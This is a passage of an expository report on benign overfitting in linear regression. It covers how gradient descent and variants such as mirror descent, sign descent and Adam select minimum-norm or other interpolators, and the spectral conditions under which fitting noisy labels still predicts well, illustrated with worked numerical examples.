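# Minimum-norm solutions of gradient descent and the conditions for benign overfitting

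## Fitting noisy labels exactly: the setting and the question

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training data exactly, including random errors, and still predicts new data almost as well as any model could. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a list of measurements, with a label, the quantity to predict. Labels usually contain noise, which is error that cannot be predicted from the input, such as a wrong thermometer reading or a mislabelled photograph. Textbooks have long taught that a model that fits the noise will predict badly, because the errors in old data are unrelated to the errors in new data. The usual remedies were to limit the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or to penalise large parameter values.

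Mathematicians understand the phenomenon best in linear regression. A linear model with more parameters than training examples can fit almost any set of labels exactly in infinitely many ways, and gradient descent, the standard training method, converges to one of these fits. Since 2019, a series of proofs has established the strict conditions under which that fit predicts well.

### Where the question came from

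Experiments with neural networks made the question pressing. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random labels but classified only 9.78 per cent of new images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. They then trained the same network on the true labels, without any of the usual precautions against overfitting. It again fitted every training image, but classified 85.75 per cent of new images correctly.

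Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, towards the 90 per cent expected from random guessing. So the noise did harm, though much less than the textbook warning suggests.

Classical learning theory was of little help here because it guarantees good prediction when the class of models that training can choose from is small, and a class that can fit random labels is not small in the relevant sense. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theory could leave out how the algorithm chooses among models that fit equally well. When a huge number of models fit perfectly, that choice determines how well the learned model predicts.

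Linear regression became the test case partly because it is simple. Zhang and colleagues noted at the end of their paper that the same puzzle arises there. The topic took hold at a 2017 programme of the Simons Institute. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) chose linear regression as "perhaps the simplest setting" in which one might hope to see the effect.

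Linear regression also approximates the training of some neural networks directly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain that the parameters of some very large networks barely move from their random starting values during training. The network's output is then approximately linear in the change of the parameters, so training amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features (the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter). However, networks used in practice also learn their features, and Bartlett and colleagues concede that even in the linear approximation the inputs do not satisfy the assumptions of their proofs.

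### The linear model

Take n training examples. Example i has an input x_i, a list of p numbers, and a label y_i, a single number. The model supposes that

y_i = x_iᵀθ* + ε_i.

Here x_iᵀθ* is the sum of the p input numbers, each multiplied by the matching entry of the unknown true parameter vector θ*. The noise ε_i has mean zero and variance σ². If the inputs are the n rows of a matrix X, and the vectors y and ε hold the labels and the noise, the n equations become y = Xθ* + ε.

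An interpolator is a parameter vector θ that fits every training label exactly, meaning that Xθ = y. If p > n and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many interpolators exist. The n inputs span only n of the p dimensions, so some nonzero vectors v are orthogonal to all of them. Each such v satisfies Xv = 0, so adding any multiple of v to an interpolator gives another.

Suppose a linear model with two parameters is trained on one example, with input (2, 1) and label 5. The parameter vectors (2, 1), (0, 5) and (1000, −1995) all fit this example exactly, but for a new input (1, 1) they predict 3, 5 and −995. Because all three fit the training data equally well, any reason to prefer one must come from something other than that fit.

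One way to choose is by size. The Euclidean norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the interpolator for which it is smallest. In the small case that is (2, 1). In general, when the rows of X are linearly independent, it has the formula

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

and multiplying by X confirms that Xθ̂ = y. Gradient descent started at zero arrives at this same vector, for reasons that the next section works through.

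How well any θ predicts depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose the inputs have mean zero, and let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be their p × p covariance matrix. The variance of the inputs along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. Σ has p orthogonal eigenvectors, and the components of the inputs along them are uncorrelated. The variances of these components are the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_p, which together form the spectrum of Σ.

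This report uses one example throughout, with n = 1,000 training examples, ten eigenvalues equal to 1, and a million eigenvalues equal to 10⁻⁴. So p is 1,000,010, and the interpolators form an affine subspace of 999,010 dimensions. Each small eigenvalue is negligible, but together they sum to 100, while the large ones sum to 10.

The excess risk R(θ) is the expected squared error of θ on a new example, minus that of θ*, the best linear predictor. On a new example the error of θ is ε + xᵀ(θ* − θ). Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, because the noise has mean zero whatever the input, and leaves

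R(θ) = E[(xᵀ(θ − θ*))²] = λ_1 d_1² + λ_2 d_2² + … + λ_p d_p²,

where d_i is the error of θ along the i-th eigenvector. This weighting matters a great deal in what follows. In the running example a parameter error of size 1 along one of the ten strong directions adds 1 to the excess risk, and the same error along a weak direction adds 0.0001.

Most proofs also need an assumption about how often the inputs take extreme values. A random quantity Z is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The standard definition, which Barzilai and Shamir (2026) use in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, requires that E[exp(Z²/t²)] ≤ 2 for some t > 0. The probability that |Z| exceeds s is then at most 2exp(−s²/t²). Normal and bounded quantities are sub-Gaussian, but exponentially distributed ones are not. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the inputs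 have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates after they are rotated onto the eigenvectors and rescaled to variance 1. Independence is the more demanding part of this assumption, since real features seldom have it.

### Signal error and noise error

Substituting y = Xθ* + ε into the formula for θ̂, and writing P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X, gives the error of the fitted parameter in one line. Averaging the excess risk over the noise gives the second line, because the cross term vanishes again:

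θ̂ − θ* = −(I − P)θ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

E[R(θ̂)] = ‖Σ^½(I − P)θ*‖² + σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹]

The first term on the right is the signal error, which contains no noise, and the second is the noise error, which does not contain θ*. Statisticians call them bias and variance.

The signal error arises because n examples cannot determine all of θ*. The matrix P projects a vector onto the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. The data contain no information about the part of θ* outside that space, and the minimum-norm interpolator sets it to zero. Hastie and colleagues observe that as p grows with n fixed, the inputs span a smaller fraction of the whole space, so more of θ* can be lost. The effect on the excess risk depends on the direction of θ*. If θ* lies along directions in which the inputs vary strongly, the span of the training inputs contains most of it. The part lost along directions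 in which the inputs vary little adds little to the excess risk, unless θ* is very large there.

The noise error arises because an interpolator has to reproduce the random part of every label, and on some data sets this requires large parameters that cause large errors on new inputs. Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Let the true parameter vector be zero, so that the labels are pure noise, say +1 and −1. The only parameter vector that fits both labels is (1, −200), because the second parameter has to turn an input difference of 0.01 into a label difference of −2. For a new input (0, 1), this vector predicts −200, but the correct value is 0.

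If each input gains a third coordinate, equal to 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, the vector (0, 0, 1) fits both labels, so the minimum-norm interpolator has norm at most 1. The extra parameter allows the noise to be fitted with much smaller weights, contrary to the classical expectation that more parameters do more damage. This is why the error from noise is typically largest when p is close to n and can fall again when p grows well beyond n.

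The excess risk depends on the direction of the parameter error as well as its size, because it weights the error in each direction by an eigenvalue. If the fit to the noise is spread over many directions in which the inputs vary little, it has little effect on the prediction for a new input. Bartlett and colleagues describe these as directions "where the label noise can be hidden", and they count them with two quantities called effective ranks, which are introduced with the first data model that satisfies their conditions. There must be enough of these directions to absorb the noise, but their eigenvalues must not add up to so much that they absorb the signal too.

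### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to the risk as the number of examples grows. If the risk tends to the best possible value, the overfitting is benign. If it tends to a finite value above the best, it is tempered. If it grows without limit, it is catastrophic. (In classification the error cannot exceed all bounds, so there the catastrophic case is an error no better than random guessing.)

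Imagine a day of temperature readings from an unreliable thermometer, and the task of drawing a curve through every one of them.

- One can estimate the temperature at each moment by a weighted average of all the readings, with weights that shoot up to infinity as the moment approaches a reading. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing with a singular kernel. The curve hits every reading, but only in a very narrow spike. Elsewhere it follows an average in which the errors of many readings cancel, so with more readings the curve approaches the truth. This is benign.
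- One can join neighbouring readings with straight lines. Each point of the curve then rests on two readings, however many there are, and their errors never average out. At a fraction t of the way between two readings the noise contributes σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages to two thirds of σ². This is tempered.
- One can run a single polynomial through all n readings. It has to bend so hard to meet each of them that it swings wildly in between, and more readings make it worse. This is catastrophic.

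Overfitting here means fitting the data more closely than the noise warrants, whether or not the predictions are poor. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) describe a common pattern in the benign cases they survey, where the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits the noise but does almost no harm on new inputs.

Training error does not distinguish interpolators that predict new examples well from those that do not. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five methods on 4,096 examples of a synthetic task in which about 15 per cent of the labels were wrong. All five had a training error of 0.001. Their excess risk, here the extra probability of misclassifying a new example, ranged from 0.001 for a method that Nikolaou built for the purpose to 0.131 for a decision tree grown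 to full depth. A random forest had an excess risk of 0.005. In Nikolaou's terms, every interpolator stores the noise, but interpolators differ in how much it affects their predictions at new inputs.

Definitions of benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting differ in which error they cover and which limit they take. Some authors apply the terms to the noise error alone. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) does so, and adds that benign overfitting in the full sense also requires the signal error to vanish. Mallinar and colleagues hold the task fixed while n grows, whereas much of the theory of linear regression lets p grow too, usually faster than n. A method can be benign in one of these limits and tempered in the other, so a claim of benign overfitting is hard to interpret without knowing what else changes as n grows. Because the terms describe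 limits, they don't strictly apply to a single data set, such as the running example at n = 1,000, whose excess risk can only be called small or large.

Mallinar and colleagues found that the neural networks that first raised this question are tempered. When they trained residual networks (a common design for image recognition) until they fitted noisy labels, the error stayed above the optimum however large the training set, and stopping training early removed most of the excess error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse as they memorised the cars, but larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy on new cats and dogs after they had fitted every random label. This does not show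 that their overfitting was benign, because the experiment compared each network with itself earlier in training, not with the best possible predictor. But it conflicts with the earlier finding that stopping early helps, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks come to behave this way.

### Two questions

For linear regression, the puzzle splits into two separate questions. The first is which interpolator training reaches. Every interpolator has zero least-squares loss, so any preference among them must come from the algorithm and its starting point. This preference is called implicit regularisation, and it changes with the algorithm.

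The second question is for which data that interpolator provably predicts well, which its small norm does not settle. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem of that kind links the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a case in which a larger norm came with a lower error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm interpolator had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 per cent. Whether the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well must therefore depend at least partly on the data, specifically on the spectrum of the inputs, the shape of their distribution, and the direction of the true parameter.

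## Gradient descent on a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. On a least-squares problem with more parameters than examples, it converges to the interpolator nearest to its starting point. If it starts at zero, that is the minimum-norm interpolator, because a vector's norm is its distance from zero. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, call this a well-known "folklore" result. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra and also shows which changes to the algorithm alter the limit.

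### The proof

Take as the loss half the mean squared training error, L(θ) = ‖Xθ − y‖²/(2n). Its gradient is Xᵀ(Xθ − y)/n, so a step of size η changes the parameters from θ_t to

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η/n) Xᵀr_t, where r_t = Xθ_t − y.

The residual r_t lists the n training errors after t steps. Suppose that the rows of X are linearly independent. Then the n × n matrix XXᵀ, whose entries are the products x_iᵀx_j of pairs of inputs, has n positive eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ … ≥ μ_n. (They describe the training sample, whereas the eigenvalues λ_i describe the distribution that the inputs come from.)

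The vector Xᵀr_t is a sum of the rows of X weighted by the training errors, so every step lies in the span of the training inputs. If a vector v is orthogonal to all the inputs, vᵀθ_t never changes. In the running example, this means θ_t keeps its starting value in 999,010 of the 1,000,010 dimensions.

Within the remaining n dimensions, the training error goes to zero. Multiplying the update by X and subtracting y gives

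r_{t+1} = (I − (η/n)XXᵀ) r_t, and so r_t = (I − (η/n)XXᵀ)^t r_0.

Each step multiplies the residual's component along the j-th eigenvector of XXᵀ by 1 − ημ_j/n. All n factors lie strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when 0 < η < 2n/μ_1, and every training error then converges to zero. If η > 2n/μ_1, the component along the first eigenvector grows unless it starts at zero.

The parameters converge as well. The total movement from θ_0 is −(η/n)Xᵀ(r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + …). The sum in brackets is a geometric series equal to (n/η)(XXᵀ)⁻¹r_0, so the limit is

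θ_∞ = θ_0 + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xθ_0).

With θ_0 = 0 this is the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator θ̂.

It remains to show that θ_∞ is the interpolator nearest to θ_0. Let θ be any other interpolator. Then X(θ − θ_∞) = 0, which means that θ − θ_∞ is orthogonal to all the inputs. But θ_∞ − θ_0 is a combination of the inputs, so the two differences are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

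‖θ − θ_0‖² = ‖θ − θ_∞‖² + ‖θ_∞ − θ_0‖².

The left side is smallest when θ = θ_∞.

Bartlett and colleagues give a shorter argument in their survey of deep learning. A vector is the minimum-norm interpolator if and only if it fits every label and is a combination of the rows of X. Any algorithm that starts at zero, takes only steps that are combinations of the rows, and ends with zero training error therefore ends at the minimum-norm interpolator. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, as long as the algorithm converges to an interpolator, this still holds if the step size varies, if each step uses a random subset of the examples, or if one adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. It also holds if the squared loss is replaced by any other loss that is smallest only where the prediction equals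 the label, such as the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors.

### One example by hand

The single training example from the last section has input x = (2, 1) and label 5. The loss is ½(xᵀθ − 5)² and its gradient is (xᵀθ − 5)x. At θ = (0, 0) the prediction is 0, so the gradient is −5 · (2, 1) = (−10, −5), and a step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.5). The prediction there is 2.5, so the error has halved. The next step is also half as long and leads to (1.5, 0.75). The parameters continue through (1.75, 0.875) towards (2, 1). Here XXᵀ is the single number ‖x‖² = 5, so the factor from the proof is 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.5.

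The same factor determines the effect of other step sizes. With a step size of 0.2, the factor is zero, so gradient descent reaches (2, 1) in one step. With 0.3, it is −0.5, so the parameters overshoot to (3, 1.5), fall back to (1.5, 0.75), and converge to the same limit. With 0.4, which equals 2n/μ_1, they alternate between (0, 0) and (4, 2) forever, and with any larger step size they diverge.

If gradient descent instead starts at (1, −2), which is orthogonal to x, the initial prediction is again 0 and the updates are the same as before, giving (2, −1.5), then (2.5, −1.25). The limit, (1, −2) + (2, 1) = (3, −1), fits the example exactly, but its norm is 3.16, compared with 2.24 for (2, 1). For the new input (1, 1) it predicts 2 instead of 3, and the training data cannot correct this because both solutions fit them exactly.

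### One example at a time

In practice, people train large models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few examples or only one. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, analyse it with an identity that goes back to work on adaptive filters in the 1990s. Suppose that step i uses the example (x_i, y_i), and let e_i = y_i − x_iᵀθ_{i−1} be the prediction error just before the step. The update is θ_i = θ_{i−1} + ηe_i x_i. For any interpolator θ, expanding the square gives

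‖θ − θ_{i−1}‖² = ‖θ − θ_i‖² + η(2 − η‖x_i‖²) e_i².

The last term does not contain θ, so each step reduces the squared distance to every interpolator by the same amount. In the hand example, the first step from (0, 0) reduces the squared distance to (2, 1) from 5 to 1.25 and the squared distance to (0, 5) from 25 to 21.25, a drop of 3.75 in both cases. The interpolator nearest at the start therefore stays nearest, and if the parameters converge to an interpolator, they converge to that one.

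The identity also gives a condition for convergence. If η is below 2/‖x_i‖² for every example, the last term is positive whenever there is an error. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the sum of these terms is finite and the errors must go to zero. If no interpolator exists, this argument fails, because some example always has an error and the parameters keep moving when the step size is fixed.

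This condition is stricter than the one for gradient descent on the full data set. In the running example, the squared length of an input is about 110, the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the bound on η is about 0.018. Full gradient descent converges in the same example with step sizes well above 1, because μ_1/n is only about 1.3.

### The order in which gradient descent fits the labels

Let u_1, …, u_n be the eigenvectors of XXᵀ that belong to μ_1, …, μ_n. After t steps from zero, gradient descent has fitted a fraction

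1 − (1 − ημ_j/n)^t

of the component of the labels along u_j. This takes on the order of n/(ημ_j) steps, so components with small eigenvalues come last. A larger step size can't remove the delay, because μ_1 limits it. The slowest component always needs at least about μ_1/(2μ_n) steps before its error falls by a factor of e.

Gradient descent converges slowly on the two-example data set from the last section, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and the single interpolator (1, −200). The eigenvalues of XXᵀ are about 2 and 0.00005. With a step size of 1, each step removes only 0.0025 per cent of the remaining error along the second eigenvector. After 1,000 steps the parameters are at about (0.02, −4.9), and they take about 184,000 steps to get 99 per cent of the way to the limit. Adding the third coordinate, equal to 1 in one example and −1 in the other, makes both eigenvalues about 2. A single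 step then reaches (0, −0.005, 1), where both training errors are below 0.0001.

It is no accident that the interpolator that took so long to reach was also the large one. The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is

‖θ̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = (u_1ᵀy)²/μ_1 + … + (u_nᵀy)²/μ_n,

so a small eigenvalue makes the solution large and also makes the approach to it slow, provided the labels have a component along that eigenvector. Noise usually has a component along every eigenvector.

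Gradient descent converges quickly in the running example. Suppose the inputs have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, as the proofs assume. The million weak directions together contribute about 100 to the squared length of every input and almost nothing to the inner products between different inputs, so they add about 0.1 to every eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. The ten strong directions raise ten of these eigenvalues to about 1.1 and leave the other 990 near 0.1. With a step size of 1, gradient descent nearly fits the ten large components in a few steps, while the error in the other 990 shrinks by a tenth per step and falls to a thousandth of its initial size after about 66 steps.

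Without a long flat tail of eigenvalues, gradient descent can take very many steps to converge. If the eigenvalues of XXᵀ fell as 1/j² and n were 1,000, the largest would be a million times the smallest. With η = n/μ_1, halving the error in the last component would then take about 693,000 steps. A training run that ends before that has not reached the minimum-norm interpolator, so theorems about that interpolator do not describe its result. Stopping early may well improve prediction, because a signal that lies along strong directions enters the labels mainly through the large eigenvalues, and gradient descent fits it before most of the noise. The section on eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank covers the risk of such runs.

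### Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty

Ridge regression reaches the same solution by another path. It minimises ‖Xθ − y‖² + λ‖θ‖², and for every penalty λ > 0 the minimiser is unique:

θ_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

As λ goes to zero, the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolator, which is why statisticians also call that interpolator "ridgeless". Setting λ to zero from the outset is different, because the unpenalised problem has infinitely many minimisers, while any positive penalty, however small, makes the minimiser unique.

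The two paths are also similar before they meet. Ridge regression fits a fraction μ_j/(μ_j + λ) of the labels' component along u_j. If λ is about n/(ηt), this is close to the fraction that gradient descent fits in t steps. Both fractions are near 1 for eigenvalues far above λ and near μ_j/λ for eigenvalues far below it. With the single example x = (2, 1), the match can be exact. The ridge solution is 5/(5 + λ) · (2, 1), so penalties of 5 and 5/3 give the first two iterates, (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.75). With several different eigenvalues, no single penalty matches all the fractions.

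Paik and colleagues prove a version of this correspondence for any convex loss f whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, when η ≤ 1/L. Let λ_T = 1/(ηT). After T steps from zero, f(θ_T) + (λ_T/4)‖θ_T‖² lies between two ridge optima, the minimum of f(θ) + (λ_T/4)‖θ‖² and the minimum of f(θ) + λ_T‖θ‖². More training corresponds to a weaker penalty. The bounds apply to the training objective, so the parameters can still differ from the ridge solutions.

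### What changes the limit

The proof depends on where the parameters start and on every step being a combination of the inputs. Changing either can change the limit. The table gives the limit (a, b) that several methods reach on the same example, x = (2, 1) with label 5. Every limit fits the example exactly.

| Method | Start | Limit | What it minimises among interpolators | Prediction for (1, 1) |
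|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | a² + b² | 3 |
| Gradient descent | (1, −2) | (3, −1) | distance from (1, −2) | 2 |
| Preconditioned by diag(1, 4) | (0, 0) | (1.25, 2.5) | a² + b²/4 | 3.75 |
| Mirror descent, entropy potential | (1, 1) | (1.82, 1.35) | a log a − a + b log b − b | 3.18 |
| Sign descent, shrinking steps | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | the larger of \|a\| and \|b\| | 3.33 |
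| Gradient descent on the square roots of a and b | near (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | a + b, for a, b ≥ 0 | 2.5 |

**The start.** With P again the projection onto the span of the inputs, the limit from a general start has the parameter error

θ_∞ − θ* = −(I − P)(θ* − θ_0) + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The starting point θ_0 affects only the signal error, where θ* − θ_0 replaces θ*, and leaves the noise term unchanged. A start close to the true parameters reduces the signal error, and a random start usually increases it. In the running example, suppose every parameter starts at an independent random value with mean zero and variance 0.01. Gradient descent never corrects the part of this starting vector outside the span of the inputs. That part adds about 1 to the expected excess risk, because each of the million weak directions contributes 0.000001. The linear approximation of a neural network avoids this problem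 because its unknown is the change in the parameters, which is zero at the start of training.

**Preconditioning.** Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a positive definite matrix M, the preconditioner, usually to speed up training. The steps then lie in the span of the vectors Mx_i instead of the x_i, and from zero the limit is

MXᵀ(XMXᵀ)⁻¹y.

This interpolator minimises θᵀM⁻¹θ. With M = diag(1, 4), the parameters can move only along Mx = (2, 4), and they fit the label at (1.25, 2.5). A larger diagonal entry in M reduces the penalty on the corresponding parameter.

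*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) studies natural gradient descent, which for linear regression uses the preconditioner M = Σ⁻¹. It converges to the interpolator with the smallest θᵀΣθ, which is the average squared prediction on new inputs. But Σ is seldom known. If one estimates it from the training inputs and inverts the estimate on the space they span, the path and speed change, but the limit is the same as for plain gradient descent, because this preconditioner maps linear combinations of the training inputs to other linear combinations of them. Whether the limit for M = Σ⁻¹ or the limit for plain gradient descent predicts better depends on the label noise and the direction of θ*.

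**Mirror descent.** This method generalises gradient descent by replacing Euclidean distance. It uses a strictly convex function ψ, the potential, and takes its steps in the transformed parameters ∇ψ(θ):

∇ψ(θ_{t+1}) = ∇ψ(θ_t) − η∇L(θ_t).

The matching notion of distance is the Bregman divergence

D_ψ(θ, θ′) = ψ(θ) − ψ(θ′) − ∇ψ(θ′)ᵀ(θ − θ′).

The Bregman divergence measures how far ψ(θ) lies above the tangent plane to ψ at θ′. It is never negative and is zero only when θ = θ′, but it is generally not symmetric. For ψ(θ) = ½‖θ‖², it equals ½‖θ − θ′‖², and mirror descent becomes gradient descent.

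In mirror descent with potential ψ, ∇ψ(θ_t) − ∇ψ(θ_0) always remains a linear combination of the inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues show that if the method reaches an interpolator, it is the one with the smallest Bregman divergence D_ψ(θ, θ_0). If θ_0 minimizes ψ, this is the interpolator with the smallest ψ. Azizan and Hassibi prove that the method converges for convex losses and small enough steps.

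The entropy potential in the table has ∇ψ(a, b) = (log a, log b), so each step multiplies the parameters by positive factors and never changes their sign. From (1, 1), the logarithms start at (0, 0) and move along (2, 1), so the parameters have the form (E², E). The equation 2E² + E = 5 gives E = 1.35, so they end at about (1.82, 1.35). Gradient descent from the same start would end at (1.8, 1.4).

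The potential in mirror descent can be chosen to favor a particular kind of solution. Azizan and Hassibi generated data with 100 parameters, only 10 of them nonzero, and trained on 50 examples. The interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute values is often the sparse one, but that sum is not strictly convex, so they used a close approximation, the norm with exponent 1.1, as the potential. Mirror descent recovered the sparse parameters after about 10,000 steps.

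These results are less robust than those for gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues found that adding momentum to the transformed parameters does not change the limit, but adding it to the parameters themselves makes the limit depend on the amount of momentum and the step size.

Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. In the hand example, both parameters rise together and meet the line of interpolators at (5/3, 5/3). With a constant step of 0.1, the prediction would go from 4.8 to 5.1 and then alternate between those values, so the steps must shrink for it to converge. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove that, for one training input x with label y, sign descent from zero converges to y · sign(x)/‖x‖₁ if the step sizes tend to zero but their sum is infinite. Here ‖x‖₁ is the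 sum of the absolute values of x's entries. No interpolator has a smaller maximum absolute coordinate.

Adam, the most common optimiser for large neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. This makes it similar to sign descent, and in a small regression experiment by Qu and colleagues it converged to the solution whose largest coordinate is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir say only that Adam and sign descent select this solution "in various regimes".

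The gradient is a linear combination of the inputs, but the vector of its signs generally is not, and with several examples no simple rule replaces that property. Sign descent is a form of steepest descent, in which each step is the most efficient one relative to a chosen norm. Steepest descent does not always find the interpolator that minimizes its norm. Gunasekar and colleagues tested this with two examples and three parameters, using the norm with exponent 4/3. The limit changed with the step size, and even with vanishingly small steps it was not the interpolator with the smallest norm.

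Adam also adds a small constant ε to the size of the gradient before dividing by it, to avoid division by zero. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) studies a simplified Adam without momentum or running averages, which divides each gradient entry g by ε + |g|. While the gradients are much larger than ε, this is nearly sign descent. Near the end of training they are much smaller than ε, and the method becomes gradient descent with step size η/ε. The limit depends on when this change happens, and therefore on the step size.

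They work out a related update by hand, with input (1, 2), label 0 and start (1, 1). Plain gradient descent ends at (0.4, −0.2). Their method, with a step size η between 5/54 and 7/54, ends at (0.4 + 0.4η, −0.2 − 0.2η), a different interpolator for each step size. In a larger experiment, with 100 examples and 200 parameters, the simplified Adam ended no closer to the interpolator whose largest coordinate is smallest than to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Two other common modifications are normalised gradient descent, which rescales the whole gradient according to its length, and gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient if it is too long. Both multiply the gradient by a single number, and Ghane and colleagues prove that both have the same limit as plain gradient descent.

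The findings for classification are similarly mixed. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that, on certain data sets, Adam converges to one classifier when it uses all the examples at every step and to another when it uses them one at a time. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that the solution Adam tends towards depends on how the step size changes during training.

Writing the same linear model in other parameters can also change the limit of gradient descent. Suppose that θ_i = u_i² and that gradient descent adjusts the u_i. Bartlett and colleagues report that, with infinitesimal steps and a start that tends to zero, the limit has the smallest sum of coordinates among the nonnegative interpolators, provided that it exists and fits the data. In the hand example, each u_i grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to the input x_i, so the parameter with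 the larger input becomes much larger than the other. If both u_i start at 0.01, θ tends to about (2.49, 0.016), and this limit approaches (2.5, 0) as the start shrinks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) shows that, for a class of such rewritings, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps traces the same path in θ as mirror descent with a suitable potential.

θ can also be written as the product of two weight matrices, which gives a two-layer linear network. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) shows that the part of the first layer orthogonal to the inputs never changes during training. The corresponding part of θ can still change, because it is the product of that fixed part and the second layer, which does change. The network converges to the minimum-norm interpolator if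 the starting weights satisfy an extra orthogonality condition, which wide networks with suitably scaled random weights nearly satisfy. For general nonlinear models, Azizan and Hassibi prove only a local result. If training starts close enough to the nearest interpolator, it ends at an interpolator that is much closer to that one than the starting point was.

### Small norm and test error

The theorem identifies the solution that gradient descent reaches, but it does not establish how well that solution predicts. The proof does not depend on where the labels come from, so the theorem holds even for purely random labels, which no model can predict.

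Bartlett and colleagues explain why the usual bounds on test error in terms of the norm cannot prove benign overfitting when the labels are noisy. These bounds hold for every distribution of inputs, so they must also hold if the new inputs are the training inputs again, with fresh noise in their labels. On input x_i the interpolator predicts the old label y_i, while the best prediction is x_iᵀθ*. The two differ by the old noise ε_i, so the excess risk is σ² on average, however small the norm. A bound that covers this case can never fall below σ², but benign overfitting requires the excess risk to go to zero. Any proof of benign overfitting therefore has to use an assumption about how new inputs differ from the training inputs.

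## A few large eigenvalues and a long flat tail: the case the proofs cover

The minimum-norm interpolator predicts well when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and weakly in a huge number of others, which absorb the noise. Bartlett and colleagues proved this with upper and lower bounds on the excess risk that hold for any number of examples. The bounds match up to a constant factor for the error from noise but are looser for the error from signal. The running example has a spectrum of this kind.

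### How the tail absorbs the noise

Each input has ten strong coordinates, the head, and a million weak ones, the tail. If H holds the head coordinates of the 1,000 training inputs and T holds their tail coordinates, then XXᵀ = HHᵀ + TTᵀ.

The tail contributes about 100 to the squared length of every input, and for normally distributed inputs this contribution varies by only about 0.14 from one input to the next. The inner product of two different inputs' tails is only about 0.1 in size. So TTᵀ is close to 100 times the identity matrix, and its 1,000 eigenvalues all lie between about 94 and 106.

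Let s be the sum of the tail eigenvalues, here 100. Replacing TTᵀ by sI in the formula θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives, for the head parameters,

θ̂_head ≈ Hᵀ(HHᵀ + sI)⁻¹y.

This is ridge regression on the ten strong coordinates with a penalty of 100, although the loss contains no penalty. The ridge fit leaves a residual e = y − Hθ̂_head on the training labels, and the tail parameters fit this residual, with θ̂_tail ≈ Tᵀe/s.

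At the training inputs, the tail parameters contribute TTᵀe/s ≈ e, which is the whole residual. At a new input with tail t they contribute

(tᵀt_1 e_1 + … + tᵀt_n e_n)/s,

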